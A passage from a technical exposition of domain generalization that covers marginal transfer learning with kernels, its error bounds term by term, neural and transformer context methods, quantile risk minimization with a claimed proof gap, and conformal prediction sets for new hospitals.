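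Pooling is the special case in which k_P equals 1 for every pair of hospitals, so the marginal has no effect on the prediction. If k_P is 1 for a hospital with itself and 0 for any two different hospitals, the objective splits into N separate problems, and the fitted f is zero at every new hospital. Values between 0 and 1 for different hospitals give a known method for multi-task learning. Blanchard and colleagues also tried these values, but pooling always did better on new environments.

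For a bounded, closed input space and Gaussian kernels, the average risk of the fitted f provably converges to the lowest that any function of P_X and x can achieve. Both N and n must grow, with N growing faster than log n but no faster than some power of n, and λ must shrink slowly enough. The result holds for every Q, including those where P_X does not help prediction, though the limit may then be no better than pooling.

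Their synthetic experiment satisfies Lemma 1 exactly. Each environment is an ellipse rotated by a random angle, with points on one side of the long axis labelled 1 and points on the other side labelled −1. All the ellipses have the same centre, so the mean of the inputs reveals nothing and the learner has to pick up their orientation. Pooling had an error of about 50% at every sample size. Marginal transfer had these error rates:

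| Examples per environment | 16 environments | 64 environments | 256 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.0% | 33.1% | 31.7% |
| 32 | 30.4% | 29.3% | 23.9% |
| 256 | 23.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

With eight points per ellipse, even 256 ellipses are of little use. Eight points give a poor estimate of the orientation, so the learner can't relate this feature of the marginal to the labels.

The gains on more realistic data varied a good deal:

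- **Parkinson's disease.** The task was to predict clinicians' symptom scores from voice recordings made at home. With 100 recordings from each of 35 people, the root mean square error was 7.5 points, against about 12 for pooling. With only ten people it was 12.7 against 13.5.
- **Satellites.** The task was to tell which of two jointly launched microsatellites had produced a simulated radio measurement, with each launch as an environment. Using all the data from 40 launches, the error was about 4% against 5% for pooling. With five measurements per launch, pooling was slightly ahead on average.
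- **Flow cytometry.** With 20 patients and 16,384 cells from each, the error was 8.6% against 9.3%.

The last gain is surprisingly small for the application that motivated the method. One possible reason is that k′ was linear in this experiment, so the predictor received only the mean of each patient's cells, not their spread or clustering.

### Checking whether the marginal will help

Lemma 1 gives a condition for complete success. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, study when unlabelled data can help at all. They use conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A when C is already known. It is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C.

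Let S be a set of further unlabelled inputs from the same environment e as x. These can improve the prediction of y only if I(S; y | x) > 0. For someone who knows e, other patients' test results carry no information about this patient's diagnosis, so S can bear on y only by way of e. The data-processing inequality, by which no intermediate step can add information, then gives

I(S; y | x) ≤ I(e; y | x) and I(S; y | x) ≤ I(S; e | x).

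A gain therefore requires both right-hand sides to be positive. The environment must help predict the label once x is known, and S must provide information about the environment that x alone does not. If S identifies the environment exactly, the first condition is sufficient.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of y given x is the same in every environment, so knowing the marginal distribution of x cannot improve on the best predictor that uses x alone. The marginal also doesn't help when a single input already identifies its environment. Müller and colleagues give the example of magnetic resonance images from different brands of scanner. If the edge of an image identifies the brand, an ordinary predictor can already adjust for it, and more images add nothing.

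Even when both requirements hold, there may be no gain. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 2] in environments A and B and uniform on [1, 3] in environment C. A and B attach different labels to inputs below 1, and all three agree above 1. Knowing the environment would help for inputs below 1, and for an input of 1.5 a larger set would reveal whether it came from C. But inputs below 1 come only from A or B, whose marginals are identical, so S never helps where help is needed. (The numbers here simplify a counterexample that Müller and colleagues construct.)

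A learner can check the requirements by training ordinary models on data from the training environments. Two models predict the environment, one from x alone and one from x and S. Three others predict the label, one from x alone, one from x and S, and one from x and the true environment. Müller and colleagues ran this comparison on four data sets. They left out each environment in turn in the first two, and a single chosen environment in the others.

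| Data | Environment identified from one input | Environment identified from a set | Does knowing the environment help? | Does the set help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five overlapping groups of points | 86–91% | 100% (32 inputs) | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic images, predicting an object's size | 44–50% | 98–99.6% (128 inputs) | Yes | Yes |
| PACS, images in several styles, Art left out | 99.7% | 100% (4 inputs) | No | No |
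| OfficeHome, everyday objects, Product left out | 86.2% | 98.5% (4 inputs) | No | No |

In the first data set, y rises with x within every group but falls with x when the groups are merged, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Linear models that took the set as an input recovered the rising trend, even in a group left out of training. More flexible models sometimes failed when the left-out group lay at the end of the range, where they had to extrapolate.

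The check's reliability depends on the models. If the true relation is curved and the learner fits straight lines, the best line depends on where the inputs lie, so the marginal can seem informative, and be useful in practice, even under covariate shift. Conversely, a model trained on too little data may fail to use a marginal that would help.

Müller and colleagues also use the set S to detect likely failures. The network compresses S into a summary vector, and they measure its distance to the nearest summaries from the training data. They flag the environment as new if this distance exceeds a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of distances on validation data from the training environments. In one test, they trained models to predict hourly bicycle rentals in spring, summer and autumn, then applied them to winter. The squared error rose from 2.1 to 5.7 with the set as an input and from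 2.2 to 6.1 without it, so the set did little to prevent the failure. But the distances separated winter from the other seasons perfectly, while distances computed from single inputs were only slightly better than chance.

The detector was applied to handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training and the opposite label in the test. An ordinary network was 84.6% accurate in the training environments and 10.2% accurate in the new one, while a network trained to ignore colour was about 73% accurate in both. Switching to the second network whenever the detector flagged a set of images gave 84.1% in the training environments and 73.1% in the new one. These sets were large, with 1,024 images each.

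Such a detector responds only to changes in the marginal distribution of the inputs, so it would miss a hospital with familiar patients and reversed labels. The familiar data in these tests came from the training environments themselves, so the results don't show whether the detector would also flag an ordinary new environment drawn from Q. It might well do so, because it had only three seasons to learn from.

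### Neural versions

Kernel methods need a lot of computation on large data sets and are hard to apply to raw images. Zhang and colleagues replace the mean embedding with a learned one. A context network turns each of K unlabelled inputs into a vector, and the predictor takes the average of these vectors as input alongside x. Each training batch comes from a single environment, and the loss is measured on predictions that use this average, so the context network learns to summarize the features of a batch that help prediction. A simpler variant recomputes a network's normalization statistics, the means and variances it uses to rescale its internal signals, on each batch from the new environment.

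Zhang and colleagues tested both on handwriting, with each writer as an environment. Other characters by the same person can resolve whether an ambiguous shape is a "2" or an "a". In one example, their model misclassified an "a" as a "2" when adapting to two unlabelled characters, but classified it correctly when adapting to 50. Across 35 new writers, both variants averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for pooling. Accuracy on the worst writer rose from 62.9% to 67.8% with the context network and to 72.6% with the normalization method. When training batches mixed different writers, the context network's average fell to 81.5%, so most of its gain depended on grouping by environment.

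Later work uses different summaries. *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (Yan and Guo, 2025) uses the mean of a batch's features to adjust a trained model, and reports state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) clusters training samples, treats the clusters as pseudo-domains, and adds information about them to each input's features.

Because averaging past inputs can obscure the one example that matters, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, use a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which can attend to earlier unlabelled inputs individually. They prove that an ideal version matches the pooled predictor when it has no context, and approaches the best predictor for the environment as the context grows. The second result assumes that the context eventually reveals whatever feature of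 the environment matters for the current input. Unlabelled inputs can reveal only the marginal, so this is in effect the condition of Lemma 1. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) treats in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to its prompt without changing its parameters, as domain generalization with two-stage sampling. The pretrained transformer approximates an operator that maps the distribution behind the prompt to a function, which is then applied to queries. This function is again f(P_X, ·), and a longer prompt gives a better estimate of P_X.

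On the handwriting data, Gupta and colleagues' transformer was 78.7% accurate with no unlabelled characters, 87.2% with 25 and 87.8% with 100, compared with 79.3% for pooling. Zhang and colleagues' averaging method was 83.9% accurate with 25 characters but only 49.5% with none, so it can do much worse than pooling when there is no unlabelled data from the new environment.

The gain on hospital data has a different explanation. The task was to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital left out of training. Pooling reached 68.6% accuracy, while the transformer trained with context reached 92.0% when given no context images and 90.8% when given 100. The gain can't have come from the new hospital's marginal, because the transformer achieved it without receiving any of the hospital's other images. Training on contexts that mixed images from all the hospitals worked equally well. The architecture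 alone doesn't explain the gain either, since the same transformer trained without context reached only 50.1%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that learning to find relevant images in the context makes the network better at extracting features from each image.

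## The error bound for marginal transfer learning, term by term

The kernel algorithm for marginal transfer picks the function f(P_X, x) that minimizes the training loss plus a penalty on ‖f‖. The training loss can differ from the average risk at a new hospital because the training data include only N hospitals, and because the algorithm estimates each hospital's marginal from a sample of only n patients. Blanchard and colleagues bounded both effects in 2011 and published a simpler bound in 2021. The 2011 proof is the better place to start because it bounds the two effects separately.

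### The statement

Let R̂(f) be the training loss, with equal weight for each hospital and with f receiving the empirical marginals. Let R_∞(f) be the idealized average risk, in which f receives the new hospital's true marginal. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The loss never exceeds B_ℓ and is Lipschitz in the prediction, which means that changing the prediction by t changes the loss by at most L_ℓ × t.
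- The kernels are bounded. There are three of them: k_X compares patients, k′ defines the embedding Ψ(P) of a marginal, and K compares embeddings. Their feature vectors have lengths of at most B_k, B_k′ and B_K, all equal to 1 for Gaussian kernels.
- The feature map Φ_K of the kernel K satisfies a Hölder condition: ‖Φ_K(v) − Φ_K(w)‖ ≤ L_K ‖v − w‖^α, for some α between 0 and 1. Hospitals with nearly equal embeddings therefore get nearly equal predictors.

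**Theorem.** For any r > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of environments and examples, every f with ‖f‖ ≤ r satisfies

|R̂(f) − R_∞(f)| ≤ c × [ r B_k L_ℓ B_k′ L_K ((log N + log(1/δ))/n)^(α/2) + r B_k L_ℓ B_K/√N + B_ℓ √(log(1/δ)/N) ],

where c is a numerical constant.

Call these the marginal term, the complexity term and the confidence term. The theorem places no condition on Q.

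The 0-1 loss isn't Lipschitz, because it jumps when the prediction changes sign. Support vector machines instead use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f), where y = ±1 is the label. The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss. It is unbounded in general, but when ‖f‖ ≤ r, |f| is at most r B_k B_K, so the hinge loss is at most 1 + r B_k B_K.

### The marginal term

The proof introduces an intermediate quantity, the training loss f would have if it received each training hospital's true marginal P_i instead of the empirical P̂_i. The marginal term bounds how much this substitution changes the training loss.

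In a kernel space, the value f(P, x) is the inner product of f with the feature vector of the pair (P, x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, replacing P̂_i with P_i changes the prediction by at most r times the distance between the two feature vectors. The kernel on pairs is a product, so this distance is at most B_k times the distance between the hospital parts. The Hölder condition then gives, for every x at once,

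|f(P̂_i, x) − f(P_i, x)| ≤ r B_k L_K ‖Ψ(P̂_i) − Ψ(P_i)‖^α.

It remains to bound the distance between an average of n independent feature vectors and its expected value. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for vectors limits this distance to 3B_k′ √(log(2/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ. The number of attributes in x does not appear in this bound because an average of bounded vectors converges at the same rate in any dimension, whereas estimating the full density of patients' results would get much harder with each extra attribute. The proof needs the inequality to hold at all N hospitals simultaneously, so it allows each a failure probability of δ/N, which introduces the log N.

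This argument uses no labels. A larger n in this theorem mainly improves the estimate of each marginal, and unlabelled records would improve it just as well.

For a Gaussian K with bandwidth σ, the squared distance ‖Φ_K(v) − Φ_K(w)‖² equals 2 − 2exp(−‖v − w‖²/(2σ²)), which is at most ‖v − w‖²/σ². So α = 1 and L_K = 1/σ. A small bandwidth lets the predictor distinguish similar hospitals but also amplifies errors in the embeddings. The kernel exp(−‖v − w‖/σ), which has a kink at zero, only achieves α = 1/2.

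Pooling corresponds to a constant K, so L_K = 0 and the marginal term vanishes. For the same r, pooling therefore has the smaller bound, and marginal transfer can do better only if it can achieve a lower R_∞(f) than pooling can. Pooled records still come from N hospitals, so pooling does not change (N, n) to (1, Nn), which would describe Nn patients from a single hospital. The survey by Wang and colleagues makes this substitution and, because the bound generally grows, takes the theorem as evidence that separate data sets are better than a pooled one.

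The inequality for f(P̂_i, x) also applies to embeddings that are wrong for other reasons. *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* (2021) bounds the excess risk when the training data has no environment labels and the learner clusters it into pseudo-domains, using the cluster centres in place of the true embeddings. If the clusters don't match the hospitals, a larger n won't necessarily bring the centres closer to the true embeddings.

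### The complexity and confidence terms

The rest of the proof compares the training loss under the true marginals with R_∞(f). As with pooling, part of the difference comes from sampling patients and the rest from sampling hospitals.

Once we fix the hospitals, all Nn records are independent, though they don't share a distribution. McDiarmid's inequality and a Rademacher argument give a gap of order 1/√(Nn), which is so small that the theorem absorbs it into c. Across hospitals, the N true risks are independent draws, and the same two tools give

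2 r L_ℓ B_k B_K/√N + B_ℓ √(log(1/δ)/(2N)).

The factor r/√N comes from the Rademacher complexity of a ball of radius r in a kernel space. When N feature vectors are given random signs and added, most of the sum cancels, leaving a vector of length about √N. The f of norm r that correlates best with the signs points along this vector, so their inner product is about r√N. Dividing by N gives r/√N.

### What the terms come to

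For 35 patients with 5,000 cells each, the size of a flow cytometry experiment discussed below, the marginal term is 0.036, the complexity term 0.17 and the confidence term 0.29, with δ = 0.05, α = 1 and every constant set to 1. Ten times as many cells per patient would reduce the total from 0.50 to 0.47, while ten times as many patients would reduce it to 0.19.

That doesn't mean it is always best to spread a fixed number of records over more environments. Here are three ways to divide up 175,000 records:

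| Environments × records | Marginal term | Complexity term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 350 × 500 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 3,500 × 50 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

One record from each of 175,000 hospitals would be ideal for pooling, but a learner that uses the marginal needs enough records from each hospital to estimate that hospital's marginal.

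We calculated these totals with constants set to 1, but their actual values differ. If we keep the numerical factors from the proof and set only the kernel and loss constants to 1, the 35-patient total rises from 0.50 to about 0.71, for a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. Using a K with α = 1/2 in the original calculation would raise the marginal term from 0.036 to 0.19, slightly above the complexity term.

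The radius r matters most. It multiplies both the marginal and the complexity terms, and it has to be large if the right predictor changes sharply with the marginal or with x. The penalty λ limits r. The fitted f̂ can't have a higher penalized loss than the zero function, so λ‖f̂‖² ≤ B_0 and ‖f̂‖ ≤ √(B_0/λ), where B_0 is the largest loss from predicting zero (1 for the hinge loss). With the hinge loss and λ = 0.01, this allows r = 10, and the complexity term for 35 patients becomes 1.7.

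### Two models of how the data arise

The journal version starts from a weaker assumption. In Blanchard and colleagues' agnostic generative model, each hospital's entire data set is one draw from a distribution over data sets. Different hospitals' data sets are independent, but they assume nothing about the records within a data set. Patients may have infected each other, the same person may appear twice, and large hospitals may differ systematically from small ones. The special case they call the 2-stage generative model is the usual two-stage sampling, with the number of records at a hospital independent of its distribution e.

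Under the agnostic model there may be no underlying e, so the risk has to refer to data sets. Let R_S(f) be the expected average loss on a new data set generated in the same way, with f receiving that data set's own empirical marginal. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f with ‖f‖ ≤ r satisfies

|R̂(f) − R_S(f)| ≤ (B_0 + L_ℓ r B_k B_K)(√log(1/δ) + 2)/√N.

n does not appear in this bound because the proof treats each hospital's average loss as a single observation. This gives N independent observations, so the argument used for pooling applies here too. The theorem doesn't need to assume a bounded loss, because the limit on ‖f‖ already bounds it.

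The drawback is that R_S may be a poor target. In the blood marker example, readings centre on +1 or −1, depending on the hospital. If every hospital supplies one reading, the empirical marginal is that reading, so f receives no information beyond x. The lowest possible R_S is then 13.6%, the error of the best predictor that takes only x, while the lowest R_∞ is zero.

For the 2-stage model, the journal version bounds the difference between the two risks. The average distance between an empirical embedding and the true one is at most 2B_k′/√n, so for equal sample sizes

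|R_S(f) − R_∞(f)| ≤ 2 r L_ℓ B_k L_K B_k′^α n^(−α/2).

Adding this to the previous bound gives a version of the 2011 theorem without log N, because the new proof needs the N embeddings to be accurate only on average rather than all at once, as the old proof required.

In the new version, when α = 1, the two parts shrink like 1/√N and 1/√n, so a sample much larger than N from each hospital hardly improves the guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggest that one can subsample to roughly n = N to save computing time. Standard solvers take time between (Nn)² and (Nn)³, so with 35 patients, going from 5,000 cells each to 35 would cut this time at least 20,000-fold.

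### Universal consistency

A learning algorithm is universally consistent if its risk converges to the lowest possible risk, whatever distribution generates the data. The kernel algorithm is universally consistent under both models if the input space is compact (closed and bounded, if inputs are vectors) and the kernels are universal. Universal kernels, such as Gaussian kernels, are those whose functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like.

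- Under the agnostic model, R_S(f̂) converges almost surely to the lowest value that any f can attain if λ → 0 and λN/log N → ∞ as N grows. The data sets can stay small.
- Under the 2-stage model with equal sample sizes, R_∞(f̂) converges in probability to its lowest value if λ → 0 and λ × min(N, n^α) → ∞. Both N and n have to grow, but at any relative speed, unlike in the 2011 version. For α = 1, the choice λ = 1/√min(N, n) works.

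The proof is short once we have the bound. Pick any ε > 0. Since the kernel is universal, some f_0 of finite norm has a risk within ε/2 of the lowest possible. Apply the bound with r = √(B_0/λ), which covers f̂, and also covers f_0 once λ is small enough. Write s for the resulting slack, and R for whichever risk is the target. Because f̂ minimizes the penalized training loss,

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + s ≤ R̂(f_0) + λ‖f_0‖² + s ≤ R(f_0) + λ‖f_0‖² + 2s.

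The penalty λ‖f_0‖² vanishes as λ → 0. The slack contains r/√N, which is of order 1/√(λN) and vanishes only if λ shrinks more slowly than 1/N. Under the 2-stage model, the marginal part also limits how fast λ can shrink, in terms of n^α.

This argument gives no rate of convergence. A smaller ε may need an f_0 with a much larger norm, and how much larger depends on Q, which the learner doesn't know. So a hospital network with 200 members can't use the theorem to work out how close it is to the best possible error. Blanchard and colleagues leave faster rates, which would need extra assumptions on Q, to future work.

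Consistency doesn't guarantee a low error at each new hospital, either. *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) describes the 2021 result as grounds to hope for a small target error in expectation over the draw of the test environment. That average can be low even if the predictor always fails at a few hospitals, and its lowest possible value may be high if the marginal carries little information about the labels.

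### More than two classes

The theorems above concern predictors that output a single number, which suits two-class problems and regression, but flow cytometry data can have many cell types. In *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization*, Deshmukh, Lei and colleagues (2019) analysed a kernel algorithm for any number of classes and proved a bound that grows only logarithmically in that number. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 multiplies the logarithm by three, whereas a bound proportional to the number of classes would grow a hundredfold. Logarithmic growth matches the best bounds known at the time for ordinary multi-class learning, so having to generalize to a new environment does not make the bound grow faster with the number of classes.

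### The bound against the experiments

The 2011 paper's only experiment lets us evaluate the bound with real constants. Blanchard, Lee and Scott trained on ten people with 1,000 cells each and tested on 25 others. They used Gaussian kernels, the hinge loss, a bandwidth of 1 for K and λ = 1, so r, L_ℓ, L_K, B_0 and the kernel bounds can all be set to 1. At 95% confidence, the journal version gives a slack of 2.42, with 2.36 from the number of people and 0.06 from the number of cells. The hinge loss can't exceed 2 when |f| ≤ 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. It would take about 5,600 people to bring the 2.36 down to 0.1.

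The observed gap was far smaller than the bound. Marginal transfer learning misclassified 1.32% of the training data and 2.29% of the data from new people, a gap of about one percentage point. The comparison is rough because the bound is for the hinge loss and the gap is in 0-1 loss. Pooling's error rates were 1.41% and 2.32%.

In the slides *Kernel Methods for Transfer Learning*, Scott reports a larger comparison that used all 35 people, with 5,000 cells each, and left out one person at a time for testing. Marginal transfer had an average error of 1.67% and pooling 1.71%, a difference of two cells in 5,000. Pooling did worse on 26 of the 35 people, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to favor one side, gave p = 0.0025. That p-value is probably too low, because any two of the 35 training sets had 33 people in common. Still, the tiny advantage looks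 fairly consistent. With the constants of the 2011 experiment, the bound's slack would shrink to the size of this difference only with about 350 million people.

The journal version replaced this data set with another from 30 donors and added the experiments on ellipses, Parkinson's disease and satellites. Its results tables include pairs of runs with the same or nearly the same total number of records, divided differently. The brackets give the sum of the three terms in the 2011 bound, again with all constants set to 1:

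| Data | Fewer environments, more records each | More environments, fewer records each |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated ellipses | 16 × 256: 23.8% (0.83) | 256 × 16: 31.0% (0.90) |
| Satellites | 10 × 45: 5.6% (1.21) | 30 × 15: 5.9% (1.15) |
| Flow cytometry, 30 donors | 5 × 16,384: 9.1% (1.24) | 20 × 4,096: 8.7% (0.65) |
| Parkinson's disease | 10 × 100: 12.7 points (1.09) | 35 × 28: 9.5 points (0.95) |

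The ordering agrees with the bound in every case but the satellites, where the two errors are close. I wouldn't conclude much from four pairs with made-up constants. The sizes of the differences don't agree at all: for flow cytometry, the sum nearly halves while the error falls by less than half a point.

The evidence for subsampling to n = N is also mixed. With 20 donors, the flow cytometry error stayed between 8.6% and 8.7% as the number of cells per donor rose from 1,024 to 16,384, which Blanchard and colleagues note fits the theory. But with 16 ellipses, increasing the number of points per ellipse from 16 to 256 reduced the error from 31.6% to 23.8%, so subsampling to n = N would have given the higher error.

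None of these later experiments ran exactly the algorithm that the theorems cover. To save time, Blanchard and colleagues replaced the kernels with finite-dimensional approximations. They bound the approximation error for one of the two methods they used, but they don't derive a risk bound from it. The linear kernels in the 30-donor experiment aren't universal, so the consistency theorem wouldn't apply there even with exact computation.

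## Guarantees that hold for most new environments

The bounds so far limit the average error across new hospitals. Doctors deciding whether to adopt a tool may care more about the chance that it does badly at their own hospital. They would then need a guarantee such as "the error is at most 15% at nine hospitals in ten".

### One distribution of errors, two readings

For a fixed predictor f, let F_f(t) be the probability, over e drawn from Q, that R_e(f) ≤ t. The bad-environment rate at threshold τ is 1 − F_f(τ). The quantile risk at level 1 − γ is

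q_{1−γ}(f) = the smallest t for which F_f(t) ≥ 1 − γ.

The bad-environment rate at τ is the share of hospitals where f's error exceeds τ. The quantile risk q_{1−γ}(f) is the lowest error level that at most a share γ of hospitals exceed. The two contain the same information, since the bad-environment rate at τ is at most γ exactly when q_{1−γ}(f) ≤ τ.

Suppose a tool has 5% error at 80% of hospitals, 20% error at 15% of them, and 60% error at the remaining 5%. Its bad-environment rate at τ = 0.3 is 5%. Its quantile risk is 5% at level 0.8, 20% at level 0.95, and 60% at level 0.99. Its average risk is 10%, although no hospital has that error rate.

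If the error at the worst hospitals rose from 60% to 100%, the average would rise to 12% and the worst case to 100%, but the quantile risk at level 0.95 would stay at 20%. A quantile ignores the size of the errors in the environments it leaves out, so γ must be a share of environments in which failure is tolerable. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose the quantile as a compromise between the average, which lacks robustness, and the worst case, which is too conservative. As γ goes to zero, the quantile risk approaches the worst case, except that it ignores environments to which Q gives probability zero.

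### A predictor checked on fresh environments

Suppose a team finishes a tool and then draws m more hospitals from Q, none of which played any part in training. A hospital passes if R_e(f) ≤ τ. If the bad-environment rate is above γ, each hospital passes with probability below 1 − γ. The draws are independent, so

Pr[all m hospitals pass] ≤ (1 − γ)^m.

Suppose a team certifies that the rate of bad environments is at most γ whenever all m independently drawn hospitals pass. If the true rate is above γ, the team will certify wrongly with probability at most (1 − γ)^m. For 95% confidence, m must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − γ), which is roughly 3/γ when γ is small.

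| Fresh environments, all passed | Bad-environment rate certified at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation does not depend on the type of predictor, the number of attributes or the shape of Q. The test still works after a failure, but it needs more hospitals. Certifying a failure rate of at most 10% takes 46 hospitals if the predictor fails at one and 61 if it fails at two.

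The team doesn't need to choose τ in advance. It can report the largest of 29 errors as an upper bound on the quantile risk at level 0.9, and this bound holds with probability at least 95%.

The symmetry argument for the two-stage model shows that, with 19 tested hospitals, the chance that the next one has a higher error than all of them is at most 5%. This 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 hospitals that the team might have drawn. For some sets, the largest error is unusually low and many other hospitals exceed it. With 95% confidence, the team can therefore conclude only that at most 15% of hospitals have a higher error than the largest one it observed.

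The team also has to estimate each R_e(f), say from n labelled patients. It can allow for this by using a stricter test, in which the measured error must be at most τ − ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, a hospital whose true error is above τ passes this test with probability at most η = exp(−2nε²). The probability that all m hospitals pass is then at most

(1 − γ(1 − η))^m.

With 1,000 patients per hospital and a margin of five percentage points, η is below 0.01 and 29 hospitals still suffice for a rate of 10%. With 100 patients per hospital, the team needs 75 hospitals for the same margin, or 29 if it widens the margin to 15 points. More patients per hospital can therefore shrink the margin, but they can't reduce the number of hospitals needed below 29.

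### Choosing the predictor on the same environments

These figures no longer hold if the team uses the same hospitals to choose the tool. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate tools, each bad at 20% of hospitals, and the tools fail independently. There is a 79% chance that at least one of them passes at all 29 hospitals. To cover every candidate in a finite class H, we can add up the probabilities that each bad candidate passes and require |H|(1 − γ)^m ≤ 0.05. For 1,000 candidates and γ = 0.1, this takes 94 hospitals.

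Quantile risk minimization, the method of Eastwood and colleagues, makes the quantile the training objective: choose the f with the smallest q_{1−γ}(f). The learner has only N measured errors R̂_1(f) to R̂_N(f) from which to estimate the distribution F_f. The obvious estimate puts weight 1/N on each, which amounts to assuming that no new hospital can have a higher error than the worst training hospital. Eastwood and colleagues smooth the estimate by replacing each measured error with a small bell curve around it:

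F̂_f(t) = (1/N) Σ_i Φ((t − R̂_i(f))/h),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. One of their rules for the bandwidth h is (4/(3N))^0.2 times the standard deviation of the N errors. Each training step computes the errors, finds the quantile of F̂_f numerically, and adjusts the predictor to lower it.

Take ten hospitals with errors of 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18 and 28%. At level 0.9, the unsmoothed quantile is 18% and the smoothed one is 23%. At level 0.99 they are 28% and 33%. Fitting a single normal distribution, an alternative that Eastwood and colleagues also analyse, gives 21% and 28%. Ten hospitals provide hardly any evidence about the worst 1%, so at level 0.99 the answer comes mostly from the assumed shape of the tail. (As the level approaches 1, the method favours predictors with equal errors in all training environments, which under further conditions leads it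 to the causal predictor.)

### Why quantiles are harder to bound than averages

The proofs for the average risk work because replacing one hospital barely changes an average of N errors. The same replacement can move a quantile across the whole range of the loss. Suppose a tool has an error of 5% at 90% of hospitals and 60% at the others. If the share of high-error hospitals rises from 10% to 10.1%, a change that no realistic sample of hospitals can detect, the average risk rises only from 10.5% to about 10.6%, but the quantile risk at level 0.9 jumps from 5% to 60%.

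A bound must therefore either assume that F_f has no such gaps or apply to a slightly lower level than the one measured. Eastwood and colleagues argue that the difficulty arises because a quantile can't be written as an expectation over the distribution of losses. The superquantile, the average error over the worst fraction γ of environments, can be written in terms of expectations and doesn't jump in this way.

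Their Theorem D.1 lowers the level. With probability at least 1 − δ − 8𝒩exp(−Nε²/(64L)), every f in the class is supposed to satisfy

q_{1−γ−B−ε}(f) ≤ q̂_{1−γ}(f) + t_n,

where q̂ is the quantile of the smoothed estimate. The terms are as follows:

- t_n limits how far any predictor's true error exceeds its measured error, at all N training environments at once. It shrinks as n grows, and ordinary learning theory supplies it.
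- ε is the loss of level from having seen only N environments.
- B is the bias that smoothing introduces, and it is small if F_f is smooth and h is small.
- 𝒩 is the number of distributions needed to come within ε/16 of every estimate F̂_f that the class could produce.
- L limits how much smoothing can magnify a change in the unsmoothed estimate. For the kernel estimate, L = 1.

The constants are large. Even with 𝒩 = 1, getting the exponential term below 0.05 at ε = 0.05 takes about 130,000 environments. For the kernel estimate with a suitable bandwidth, Eastwood and colleagues derive a total loss of level of order (log N/N)^{β/(2β+1)}, where β measures the smoothness of F_f. For β = 1 and 1,000 environments, this is 0.19, ignoring constants. They acknowledge that the level is a precise probability only with many environments, but with few environments it still controls how conservative the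 predictor is.

A more serious problem is that the proof has a gap. For one fixed predictor, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the difference between the true distribution of errors and the unsmoothed estimate to ε, except with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²). To cover the whole class, the proof adds up failure probabilities over the 𝒩 distributions. But the distribution that a predictor produces depends on which environments were drawn, so a small number of distributions can correspond to an unlimited number of predictors, each of which fails on different draws.

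A counterexample shows that the theorem itself fails. Suppose each hospital's data consists of one patient repeated n times, and no two hospitals have patients with the same inputs. Across hospitals, the patients' severity scores are uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1. The class contains every predictor that gives the correct score for finitely many patients and 0 for everyone else, and the loss is the absolute error. For any draw of N hospitals, some predictor in the class gives the correct score for all N patients. Its estimated quantile risk at level 0.9 is near zero, but its true quantile risk at that level is 0.95. With a small fixed bandwidth and enough hospitals, every term in the bound is small, so the inequality fails on every draw.

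For a finite class, we can repair the argument by using a union bound over predictors instead. The loss of level is then √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2N)), and the bound needs no smoothing. With 1,000 predictors and δ = 0.05, the loss is 0.23 for 100 hospitals and 0.07 for 1,000. The repair extends to an infinite class if finitely many of its predictors can approximate the errors of all the others in every environment, which is not true of the class of memorizing predictors.

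In a simulation by Eastwood and colleagues with 1,000 environments and 200,000 examples in each, the predictor trained for each level had the lowest risk at that level. They suggest selecting 100 US hospitals at random, training on them at the desired level, and deploying to all US hospitals. A team with 100 hospitals could also train on 71 and keep 29 for the pass-all test, whose guarantee doesn't depend on how the training went.

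### Prediction sets for a new environment

A team can also fix the probability of success and let the data determine how precise the predictions are. Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of possible labels, such as an interval of blood pressures, that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. It works with any trained model μ̂. A common version scores each labelled record by the size of its residual, s(x, y) = |y − μ̂(x)|. For a new input x, it returns every label y whose score s(x, y) is at most a threshold T. T must be computed from records that were not used to train μ̂.

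For a patient at a new hospital, the coverage statement is

Pr[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over the draw of all the hospitals, old and new, and their patients. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, get this from a single record per hospital. Pick one record at random from each of m calibration hospitals. Their scores and the new patient's score are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 (ignoring ties), so it is at most the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest of the others with probability at least 1 − α. That rank has to be m or lower, since otherwise the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. So m must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 hospitals for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%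 and 99 for 99%.

However, the method discards most of the data. When Dunn and colleagues repeated the random selection 1,000 times on the same simulated data, with 100 groups of 100 observations, the lower end of the 90% interval ranged from −3.7 to −1.2.

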